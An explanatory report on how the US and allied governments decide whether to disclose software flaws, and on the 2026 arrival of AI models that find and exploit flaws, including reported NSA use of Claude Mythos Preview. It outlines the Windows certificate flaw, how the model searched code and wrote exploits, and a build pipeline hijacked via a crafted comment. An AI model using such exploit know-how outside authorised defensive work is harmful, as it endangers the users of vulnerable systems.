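Members who took both sides of the router case seriously might let the NSA use the flaw against only the ministry for three months, advise clinics to block outside access to the login page, and then tell the maker. Or they might instead keep the flaw secret for another year and then review it again. The charter permits either result, so the decision depends heavily on who takes part and how hard they argue.

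### Flaws that bypass the board

Some flaws meet the test for submission but still avoid review, in some cases because of an agreement with an outside party. Zetter describes exemptions for flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement and for those that a foreign government supplies under a memorandum of understanding. If a broker sold the router flaw to the NSA on condition that it stayed secret, the board would not decide whether to disclose it. The San Bernardino iPhone case exposed a similar problem in 2016.

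Zetter points out that a seller needs a nondisclosure agreement if it wants to offer the same flaw to other customers. The exemption for flaws bought under such agreements therefore likely covers many that other buyers already have, and the defensive case for telling the maker about those is especially strong.

Another exemption covers sensitive operations. Its details are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it applies to a few flaws or to most of the valuable ones. Agencies must keep a list of the flaws they exempt and report them to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many there are. Homeland Security might learn that the NSA had exempted a dozen flaws without learning that one of them was in a router used by clinics.

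The charter also exempts flaws that government staff find through security research, or while responding to a break-in, and intend to disclose quickly. If a CISA researcher found the router error, she could report it directly to the maker. This exemption is sensible, since a review would only delay disclosure, but it makes the official figures harder to interpret because these disclosures happen outside the process.

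### What Congress asked for

Congress first wrote the process into law in December 2019, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The act required reports but did not require agencies to follow the charter or disclose any vulnerabilities.

Federal law gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to tell the congressional intelligence committees which official in each intelligence agency decides whether a flaw must go to review, and how that official decides. An agency that significantly changes how it makes these decisions must report the change within 30 days. Such a report could reveal that the NSA had quietly narrowed what it submits, though only to the committees.

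The director must also send the committees a classified report every year with the number of flaws submitted, disclosed and exempted, broken down by category. An unclassified appendix has to include only two figures, the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. In 2022, Congress required the appendix to be published. Even if officials comply, the public can't work out what share of flaws the government keeps, because the number submitted stays secret.

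### The Windows flaw of January 2020

A few weeks after the act became law, the NSA made its best-known disclosure. On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that checks digital certificates, which vouch for the identity of a website or software publisher. According to Tenable's *CVE-2020-0601* (2020), the flaw affected Windows 10 and recent versions of Windows Server, and the NSA had reported it through Microsoft's coordinated disclosure programme.

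The flaw involved elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the owner of a certificate picks a secret number *d* and multiplies a standard starting point *G* by it to get a public key, *Q* = *dG*. Anyone can see *Q* and *G*, but working out *d* from them is practically impossible. Windows recognised a trusted authority by its *Q* and failed to check that a certificate used the standard *G*. An attacker could therefore make a certificate whose starting point was *Q* and whose secret number was 1, because 1 × *Q* = *Q*. Windows would accept the attacker's signature as the authority's, so malicious software could pass as legitimate.

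The NSA disclosed this flaw to Microsoft even though it was valuable to a spy agency. The NSA later confirmed that it had put the flaw through the equities process, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020). It also let Microsoft name it as the finder. "We thought hard about that," said Anne Neuberger, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, as quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA*. The agency had reported flaws to Microsoft before, but Bekker (2020), a technology columnist, reports Neuberger saying that it had never accepted credit. Microsoft's *January 2020 Security Updates* (2020) presented the case as an example of coordinated disclosure, which the company called a proven industry practice.

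The disclosure is good evidence that the NSA sometimes reports a serious flaw in a widely used product, but weaker evidence of what the agency usually does. The US government runs Windows on a huge number of its own machines, so the defensive interest was unusually strong, and the NSA chose which case to publicise. Outsiders don't know when it found the flaw, how long the review took or whether its hackers used the flaw first. Bekker wondered whether other NSA teams had used the head start to build exploits. No evidence has emerged that they did, but the charter would not have stopped them from working on one during the review.

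The case also supports the charter's concern about patches, because by 16 January, two days after the update, other people had published code that demonstrated the attack.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

The first official count came out about five years later, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It lists 39 flaws disclosed through the process in fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were "reconsiderations" from earlier years. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published the page as the Biden administration was ending. When Zetter wrote about it in early 2025, it was the only such appendix the government had made public, although she found that the reporting requirement went back to 2018.

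The count isn't enough to confirm the old official claim that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. If that rate applied to new submissions in 2023, agencies submitted about 32 flaws and kept three. But the published page is also consistent with agencies submitting 58 and keeping 29, which would mean they disclosed only half.

The figure of 39 is also far below what earlier accounts suggest. Healey relied on reports that the board had reviewed roughly 100 flaws in about 2015 and kept two, which implies nearly 100 disclosures. The fall to 39 might mean that agencies submitted fewer flaws, kept more, sent more directly to makers under the research exemption, or changed how they count.

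The ten reconsiderations are more informative. Zetter takes them to be flaws that the board had earlier voted to keep. If so, the later reviews were not a pure formality. If the board had kept only two flaws a year since 2014, it would have held about 18 by the end of fiscal year 2022 and released more than half of them in 2023. That is possible, but a higher rate of retention seems likelier. Healey's more cautious estimate of fewer than ten a year is easily consistent with ten releases.

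We don't know why the board changed its mind about the ten flaws. Its members may have learned that someone else was using the flaws, or they may have stopped being useful. The first explanation would be worrying, because users would have been attacked through flaws the government knew about. Zetter argues that the public should know the reason, since cases of the first kind would help show how often different parties find the same flaw. Moussouris inferred from the yearly reviews that whenever one of these flaws had come up before, members must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to disclose it.

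The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also left out one of the two figures the law requires, the number of flaws known to have been patched. It listed this number as unknown, saying that the intelligence agencies do not collect the information. That is hard to reconcile with the charter, which requires an agency that reports a flaw to follow up with the maker. The more likely explanation is that agencies follow up inconsistently or that nobody records the results centrally. An agency outside the intelligence community might be following up on some flaws, but this explains the gap less well because the NSA, which keeps the records of the process, belongs to that community.

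### Objections to the process

Some critics object to the NSA handling the paperwork as secretariat, because it probably has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. In 2016 Schwartz and Knake proposed moving the job to the Department of Homeland Security. In May 2017 Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act, which would have put the review board into law with the secretary of homeland security as its chair. Congress did not pass it, and the charter kept the NSA as secretariat. TechTarget, reporting on the Windows disclosure, noted that experts had consistently criticised the NSA for keeping too many flaws secret, most loudly after WannaCry.

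The NSA's role as secretariat has a reasonable defense. The NSA circulates the submissions, but a National Security Council official directs the process and other departments can contest a decision. The NSA also has the necessary secure systems and technical staff. Its hackers do not always favor secrecy, either. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA itself wanted to tell makers about some flaws because they were so dangerous. Moving the secretariat would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would probably change less than its advocates hope. The agency that finds a flaw would still decide whether to submit it and whether an exemption applied before the secretariat had anything to circulate.

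The lack of a statute seems the more serious weakness. Agencies had largely ignored the 2010 policy without consequence, and the 2017 charter is also only policy. In May 2018 John Bolton, then the national security adviser, abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, whose holder directed the process. The charter allowed an equivalent official to take over, so the process could continue, but the episode showed how easily a White House can rearrange it. Healey told Zetter that the first Trump administration's preference for disclosure might not survive into the second, and that he could imagine a new default "to keep unless there is a reason to disclose". *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a law journal article by Willcockson, proposes a legal regime for disclosure by federal agencies.

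Critics also want to know how the board decides cases. *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (New America, 2017) welcomed the release of the rules, after the group had campaigned to reform what it called a "highly secretive process". But the charter did not make the decisions themselves public. An aide to Wyden told Zetter that the public still can't tell how many decisions are unanimous, how often agencies that hack outvote those that defend, or how many cases are appealed. These totals would not identify any flaw, so the usual argument for secrecy is weak here.

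Joyce also argued more broadly for keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the need to act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He called weighing the risks and benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government". In the White House statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*, he rejected withholding every flaw but added that he knew of no country that disclosed them all.

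This is a good answer to anyone who wants the government to disclose every vulnerability, but few of the process's critics want that. Most want tighter exemptions, better figures and rules that a president cannot drop without telling anyone. Policy is easier than law to adapt when technology changes, but a president can use that flexibility to weaken the rules as easily as to improve them.

### Is the charter still in force?

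The 2017 charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is very probably still in force as of late 2026. The clearest evidence comes from Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Intelligence Committee reported on 20 May, would order the NSA's director to evaluate whether the "existing" process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, and it names the charter of 15 November 2017 as the governing document. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, also treats the process as operating. The committee receives the classified reports on the process, so it should know whether the White House has scrapped the charter. In September, Healey and Daniel called for changes to the US process because AI is finding so many flaws, which would make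 little sense if they thought the process had lapsed.

The reporting law also still refers to the 2017 charter, but this is weaker evidence because the reference would stay there until Congress amended the law. None of this rules out a classified change like the one President Obama made in January 2014. Outsiders have also never seen the annex that defines the exemption for sensitive operations.

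## Disclosure rules and AI access in other countries, 2018 to 2026

Britain published its disclosure rule on 29 November 2018, a year and two weeks after the US charter. Australia followed in March 2019, according to WaterISAC's *Australia’s Intelligence Agency Publishes its Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2019), and Canada has also published its framework online. These three countries, the United States and New Zealand make up the Five Eyes, an alliance whose signals intelligence agencies share much of what they collect, sometimes including software flaws. The Netherlands and Germany argued for years over whether to write a rule into law.

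### Britain's Equities Process

GCHQ starts by assuming that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. To keep one secret, it needs what IPCO calls "a clear and overriding national security benefit". ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* quotes Ian Levy, then the technical director of the NCSC, on two kinds of reason that might be enough. One is an overriding intelligence case. The other is that disclosure could make the product's users less safe, as it might if few owners of the imaginary router ever installed the patch.

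IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes who decides whether to disclose a vulnerability. If a GCHQ analyst found the router's missing length check, an Equities Technical Panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies would examine it first. The case would then go to the Equity Board, chaired by a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC. Other departments attend "as required", so health officials would have a say about routers in clinics only if they were invited. The head of the NCSC chairs an Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the process works and handles cases the board refers to it. Officials review every decision within 12 months.

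The main difference from the US process is that the senior defender makes the final decision in most cases. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* calls the NCSC's head the final arbiter, although he or she can send an exceptional case to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary. The NCSC's head also works for GCHQ's director, which may weaken what looks like an advantage for disclosure. Levy defended this arrangement by arguing that an independent NCSC would be worse off, because the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws and the NCSC would see fewer of them. That is a good reason to include defenders in the process, but a weaker reason for the person who decides to report to the head of a spy agency. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement by a group of technology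 companies, objected that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community.

Some flaws never reach the panels. GCHQ's 2018 document exempts flaws that a partner has already assessed in a similar way and then shared, and flaws in software that the maker no longer supports, since nobody would write a patch. The NCSC also exempts any flaw that outsiders report to it, which it promises "will be disclosed", according to a statement quoted by Townsend, a SecurityWeek journalist. If an AI developer found the router flaw and told the NCSC, GCHQ therefore could not use the Equities Process to keep it from the maker. But GCHQ's hackers could still learn about the flaw while the maker was writing the patch.

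### What the commissioner can check

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. GCHQ invited this oversight in 2018, and the commissioner's staff visited twice in 2019 and watched an Equity Board meeting. They found that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time.

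A board that judges flaws one at a time could make a defensible decision about each and still leave the public exposed to a high combined risk. Suppose GCHQ holds 20 flaws, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one within a year. Officials might accept that risk for each flaw. But if the chances are independent, the probability that attackers find at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 100 flaws, it is above 99 per cent.

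The commissioner also wanted more involvement from ministers. IPCO expected GCHQ to send the foreign secretary a first annual report on the process and reminded the agency that he had a legal duty to consider the security of telecommunication systems.

Oversight rested on this informal invitation until December 2022. UK Government's *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022) now require the commissioner to keep the process under review, "including by way of audit, inspection and investigation". The minister told the House of Lords that the change "simply formalises existing functions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022). The commissioner reviews how GCHQ decides, but the regulations do not let him order it to disclose a particular flaw. GCHQ can no longer end this oversight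 by withdrawing its invitation. The United States has no judge in a comparable role.

Money may limit how much the commissioner can do. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among several duties the office has taken on since 2017 without extra funding. The office's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 per cent to £15.31 million, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. The commissioner does seem willing to use his legal powers to see documents. According to the same report, the Foreign Office refused to hand over assessments behind certain overseas operations, the first refusal the commissioner had met, and gave way in September 2024 after he invoked his power to compel disclosure.

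Britain does not publish the number of flaws it keeps secret. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that Britain disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it found. That figure has the same weaknesses as the NSA's 91 per cent.

### Australia and Canada

The Australian Signals Directorate makes it easier to release a flaw than to keep it. An Equity Steering Group of technical experts can release a flaw on its own authority. If the experts want to keep it, they must consider how to reduce the danger and then make the case to an Equity Board of senior managers, who can still order its release.

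ASD also makes a firmer promise than the other agencies do. If it thinks a malicious actor is likely to discover and exploit a flaw, it "will disclose the vulnerability so it can be fixed". The US and British governments treat the same finding as one consideration among many. However, ASD makes this forecast itself, and it wants the intelligence that an undisclosed flaw could provide. It includes every decision in an annual report to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, and sends a copy to the defence minister, but the report is not public.

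Canada does not promise disclosure. In CSE's *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*, the default is to take time to assess each new flaw carefully. The framework balances CSE's defensive and signals intelligence missions at every level. A technical panel drawn from both sides and CSE's research branch makes a recommendation to an Equities Review Board. One of the board's chairs comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CSE's defensive arm, and the other from signals intelligence. The national police and the domestic security service also have seats. The board has to reach consensus, and if it can't, the case goes to the heads of the two sides and then to the chief of CSE.

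In the router case, the defenders could block a decision to keep the flaw, and the spies could block a decision to report it. Nobody would tell the maker about the flaw while the two sides argued. CSE may also postpone a disclosure it has agreed to if it doubts that the maker can handle the flaw responsibly. Such a delay is sensible when the company has no security staff, but it gives the agency another reason to wait. The board must review each retained flaw at least every 12 months.

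Canada's independent intelligence review body, NSIRA, told CSE in September 2023 that it would examine the framework, including how CSE weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure. NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025), the web page for that review, listed the review as "Submitted" in July 2025 and provided only the letter that opened it. Canadians therefore have a detailed account of the framework but no published assessment of how CSE applies it.

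### Two countries that fought over a law

For years, the Dutch intelligence services used zero-days without written rules for deciding whether to report them. They also kept no central record of their decisions. As a result, neither managers nor outside overseers could check those decisions properly. The services' oversight committee called this careless in a report published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. Ministers have since said that the services' starting point is to report flaws, with exceptions to protect sources and operations.

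Dutch police face a stricter rule than GCHQ, whose decisions Britain's commissioner sees only afterwards. Under a Dutch computer crime law in force since March 2019, a prosecutor who wants to delay telling the maker about an unknown flaw must first get permission from an investigating judge.

Kees Verhoeven, a liberal member of parliament, tried to create one process for the whole government. His *Nota van wijziging* (Verhoeven, 2020) proposed giving an agency four weeks after learning of a flaw to disclose it or obtain a decision to keep it secret. An assessment body could extend the deadline once. Verhoeven removed the body from the bill because the cabinet and other parties raised so many objections to it. In the February 2021 debate, he pointed out that other countries had such bodies (Tweede Kamer, *Initiatiefwetsvoorstel-Verhoeven Wet Zerodays Afwegingsproces*, 2021). The bill did not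 become law.

In Germany the argument reached the highest court. The law allows police to install spyware on a suspect's phone to read messages before they are encrypted, which often requires an unpatched flaw. In 2017 the government opened ZITiS, an office that develops hacking tools for the police and the domestic intelligence service. The interior ministry supervises both ZITiS and the BSI, the defensive agency, so critics feared that a flaw reported to the BSI might reach ZITiS. The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group, organised a complaint against a state police law and argued that the authorities had to report every unknown flaw.

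The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint as inadmissible in June 2021, but held that the state has a duty to protect people's computers from attackers who might find the same flaw. The law must therefore regulate how an authority decides whether to close a flaw or use it. The court did not require immediate disclosure in every case. An authority could keep a flaw secret if it had properly weighed the danger against the benefit.

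The coalition that took office that December promised to go further than the court. It said the state would not buy flaws or keep them open, and that a more independent BSI would lead efforts to close them. Security officials opposed giving up the tools, the parties never agreed on a law, and the coalition collapsed in November 2024. Germany still appears to have no common federal rule.

| Country | Who decides | Default | Exempt | Who oversees | What the public sees |
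|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Equity Board; NCSC head for escalated cases | Disclose | Flaws a partner has assessed; unsupported software; outside reports, which the NCSC discloses | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The process and some inspection findings |
| Australia | Technical group can release; senior board must approve retention | Disclose | No list | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | The principles |
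| Canada | Board with one defensive and one intelligence chair | Assess carefully | Publicly known flaws | NSIRA and a committee of parliamentarians | The framework |
| Netherlands | Intelligence services for themselves; a judge for police delays | Notify, with exceptions | No single list | Intelligence oversight committee; courts | Oversight reports and the police law |
| Germany | Each agency | No common default | No common list | Courts and existing intelligence overseers | No common rule |

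### When an ally hands over the flaw

An agency that shares a flaw with an ally usually expects to control what happens to it. If the NSA shared the router flaw with GCHQ and GCHQ told the maker, the NSA would lose its access to the foreign ministry and might share less in future. The British and US processes avoid this by exempting flaws that come from the other country, so GCHQ would not consider disclosing it, as SecurityWeek explains.

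The difficulty is that the first country weighed its own interests when it decided. If Americans own 5,000 of the routers and Britons own 600,000, the US board might reasonably keep the flaw secret, because few Americans are at risk and the intelligence is good. A British board with the same facts about the ministry might disclose it. But no British board has to review a flaw that comes from the NSA, so the 600,000 British owners depend on a judgement based mainly on American interests. Under its charter, the US board also considers relations with other countries, but only as one factor among several.

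A flaw could also go unassessed in both countries. The British exemption applies on the assumption that the partner has carried out a similar assessment, but the US process has its own exemptions, including one for flaws bought under a nondisclosure agreement. If the NSA bought the router flaw under such an agreement and then shared it, the condition for the British exemption would not be met. GCHQ would know this only if the NSA told it how the flaw had been handled. No public case shows this happening, and the details of such exchanges are secret.

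Canada's written rule is better because the framework of its Communications Security Establishment also covers flaws that allies supply. The agency's experts could defer so heavily to the ally's earlier assessment that the outcome would be the same, but they would still have to open a case and consider how many Canadians use the affected product. The Australian Signals Directorate's principles cover weaknesses it discovers and do not mention those it receives.

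### Europe's 24 hours and China's 48

All these rules govern what a state does with a flaw it already knows about. The European Union and China have also passed laws requiring companies to report flaws to the state, and these laws differ in what triggers the duty to report.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including home routers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting it. If a clinic sends its router's maker a log that shows an intruder exploiting a flaw with an overlong password, the maker has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national computer security response team and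 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this on security grounds.

If an independent researcher had found the same error and nobody had used it, the maker would have no duty to report it. Most newly found flaws, including most of those that AI models find, therefore stay out of the reporting system. But the reports that do arrive concern flaws known to be exploitable, often before a patch exists. In October 2023 more than 50 security experts, among them Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, warned in an open letter that governments could misuse a collection of these reports for spying and that hackers would want to steal it. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. Legislators restricted who sees the most sensitive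 details but did not include that ban in the reporting articles. Response teams and spy agencies can be closely linked. Sweden, for example, placed its National Cyber Security Centre inside its signals intelligence agency in 2024.

The reporting duty may also expose flaws that spy agencies are using. A router maker that finds traces of a break-in usually can't tell whether a criminal or GCHQ was responsible. It would have to report the flaw either way, so response teams across Europe could soon know about a flaw that the British board had decided to keep secret.

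China's rule is much broader. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. They must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and likely harm. The rule also forbids anyone to share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's provider. It only encourages finders outside the company to report to the ministry, but the government has pressed them to do so. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer told the American developers of software used on servers around the world about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the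 flaw to it.

Researchers have tried to establish whether the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, uses what it learns this way. The earliest evidence predates the rule and comes from Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. In 2017 it compared two years of publication dates in the US national vulnerability database and in a Chinese one that the ministry runs. The Chinese database published flaws an average of 13 days after first disclosure, compared with 33 for the US one. But it was unusually slow to publish some dangerous flaws, including ones that Chinese hacking groups were using. Recorded Future suspected that the ministry was holding these back while it considered them for operations. When the company checked again a few months later, someone had changed the dates of 267 of the 268 slow entries so that the delay disappeared. The changes are good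 evidence of an attempt to hide the pattern, but they don't show what the ministry did with any single flaw, and all of these flaws were already public elsewhere.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso studied the 2021 rule in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. They used Chinese regulations, government web pages and membership lists to trace where vulnerability reports go. The industry ministry passes them to China's national response centre, which shares them with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. They also described a separate, older channel through which 151 security companies supply flaws directly to the Ministry of State Security. Those companies employ at least 1,190 researchers for this work and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. The Ministry of State Security therefore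 very probably has access to the mandatory reports, and it has the staff to exploit them. The study does not trace any reported flaw to its use in an attack.

Microsoft argued in 2022 that a rise in zero-day use by Chinese groups "likely" reflected the first year of the rule. Later counts did not rise steadily. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant attributed 7 exploited zero-days to Chinese state-backed groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. These counts are small and include only cases that defenders caught and could attribute, so they can't settle whether the rule increased zero-day use. I think access is well established and systematic use is likely, but nobody has publicly matched a company's mandatory report to a later Chinese operation.

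AI gives both systems more flaws to handle. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported progress with its own system for finding flaws. If Chinese manufacturers run such tools on their products, they will have to report each new flaw to the state within 48 hours, before most users can have a patch.

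### Allied access to the new models

Among allied countries, Britain has the best-documented access in 2026, and its declared purposes are testing and defence. The AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, according to RUSI. Such an attack requires the model to break into one machine and use information it finds there to reach others, which is closer to a real break-in than finding a single error in a file. But the institute used test environments, and officials wanted to know how well models would do on working government systems.

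*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes weekly sessions the centre ran for a month, in which teams from nine government organisations scanned the government's own public code with specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. The centre was a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, which the government has since abolished. The teams had access to models and built their own tools. One passed each body of code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. Another ran conventional scanners first, then had a model investigate the results and work out how separate weaknesses might combine into an attack.

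They produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. One of the most serious was in the automation behind an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change and make the government's build machine run commands. This might have exposed passwords and let the attacker alter the code. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

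The cost figure leaves out staff time, and some of the findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained. The centre found that models produced possible weaknesses far faster than staff could validate them. It also reported that many models near the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones if teams set up the work properly. If that holds more widely, a spy agency without access to the newest model would lose less than the attention given to early access suggests, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one pilot without a controlled comparison.

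These sessions raised almost no equities question, because the government owned the code and could fix it. That may change in the second phase, which will extend to closed-source systems. A model could then find a zero-day in a commercial product that a department had installed, and the NCSC's specialists would see it. The NCSC promises to disclose flaws that outsiders report to it, and a department might count as an outsider, but a flaw found by GCHQ's own staff would go through the Equities Process. Published documents do not make clear which rule applies when a department and GCHQ staff find a flaw together.

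The government also has to send closed code to the model's provider, unless it can run the model itself. Aybars Tuncdogan, who wrote the RUSI commentary, warns that Britain could come to depend on foreign companies whose prices, safety rules or export controls might change. He suggests using the best commercial models for less sensitive work and domestic or open-source ones for secret material. Neither the government's account of the pilot nor his commentary describes any use by GCHQ's intelligence staff or the National Cyber Force, so it is not publicly known whether they have the models. In the United States, the NSA's use of Mythos did become public.

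No allied government appears to have revised its equities rule for AI. ASD's principles did not mention AI in July 2026, and neither did CSE's framework in November. IPCO adopted a framework in 2024 for inspecting how public authorities use AI, but it concerns their surveillance powers. The existing rules mostly cover the new tools anyway, since a flaw that CSE finds with a model is still one that it discovered. The volume of findings is the harder problem, because these procedures call for expert panels to study each flaw individually. British officials have now seen nine organisations produce 407 findings in a month.

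## How the NSA got early AI tools, April to June 2026

Programs could find some software flaws without human help long before 2026. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and patched one another's software, though only on a simplified system built for the contest. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. Its finalists combined language models with older testing tools and ran them on real open-source code, where they found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and 18 that were already in the code. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google's analysts had picked up signs of the attackers' plans, so the discovery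 was not fully independent, but it still deprived the attackers of a secret flaw.

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

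*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff ran the search. They put a program in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a flaw. To spread the work, they first had it rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely the file was to contain an interesting bug. Code that handles logins could score a 5, so a search of the imaginary router would probably have reached the missing length check early. The model then read the code, guessed at a weakness, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. A second copy of the model checked whether the reported flaw was real and worth pursuing.

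A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash any machine running the system. Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and the two earlier models took full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

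These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders could check few of them in April because software makers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. But Anthropic sent them the most severe bugs first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The Firefox test measured only exploit writing, because the flaws were already fixed in the next version of the browser.

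Outside assessments support the general claim. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. Britain's AI Security Institute found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any other it had tested, according to The Next Web (2026). Progress in exploit writing probably matters as much to a spy agency as the number of flaws, because the agency can't use a flaw in an operation until someone has turned it into a reliable exploit.

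Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners besides itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would have access. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and described the project as an attempt to use the model's abilities "for defensive purposes". Anthropic did not name the NSA in the announcement, but said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

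### From briefings to the first reports of use

Those discussions began before the launch. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had briefed senior people across the government, including at CISA and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Fortune (2026) repeats an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks. One unnamed person said that NSA analysts were only chatting casually about the release at this stage.

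On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, based on two unnamed sources. One said the NSA was among the organisations Anthropic had not named, and one said other parts of the Defense Department were also using the model. Earlier that year, the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over what the military could do with its models. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not reply. The sources did not establish how the NSA was using the model. Axios noted that other organisations were mostly scanning their own systems. It is reasonable to guess that the NSA's early use was similar, but this is unconfirmed.

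On 30 April Bloomberg reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on unnamed officials. They said the agency was comparing Mythos with other tools it used and was impressed by the model's speed and efficiency. They did not say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. It was also unclear whether anyone in the government had used the model for attacks.

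This search could serve either mission, since both the NSA's classified networks and its foreign targets run Windows. The NSA would not need Microsoft's cooperation to find unpatched flaws, because Mythos Preview can work on software whose source code is secret. Nobody has said publicly how many of the flaws found in this search, if any, the agency reported.

Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, was also looking for flaws. Digital Today reports that the company was using Mythos to find and patch them faster, and ProPublica describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as they raced to fix what the model had found. This should have limited the value of any flaw the NSA kept secret, since Microsoft might find it within weeks. The limit would have been weaker for flaws in products from smaller companies without access to the model, such as the router's maker.

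### Engineers inside the agency

The Financial Times published the first detailed report of offensive work in the first week of June. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), the newspaper reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. It cited two people familiar with the arrangement, who expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

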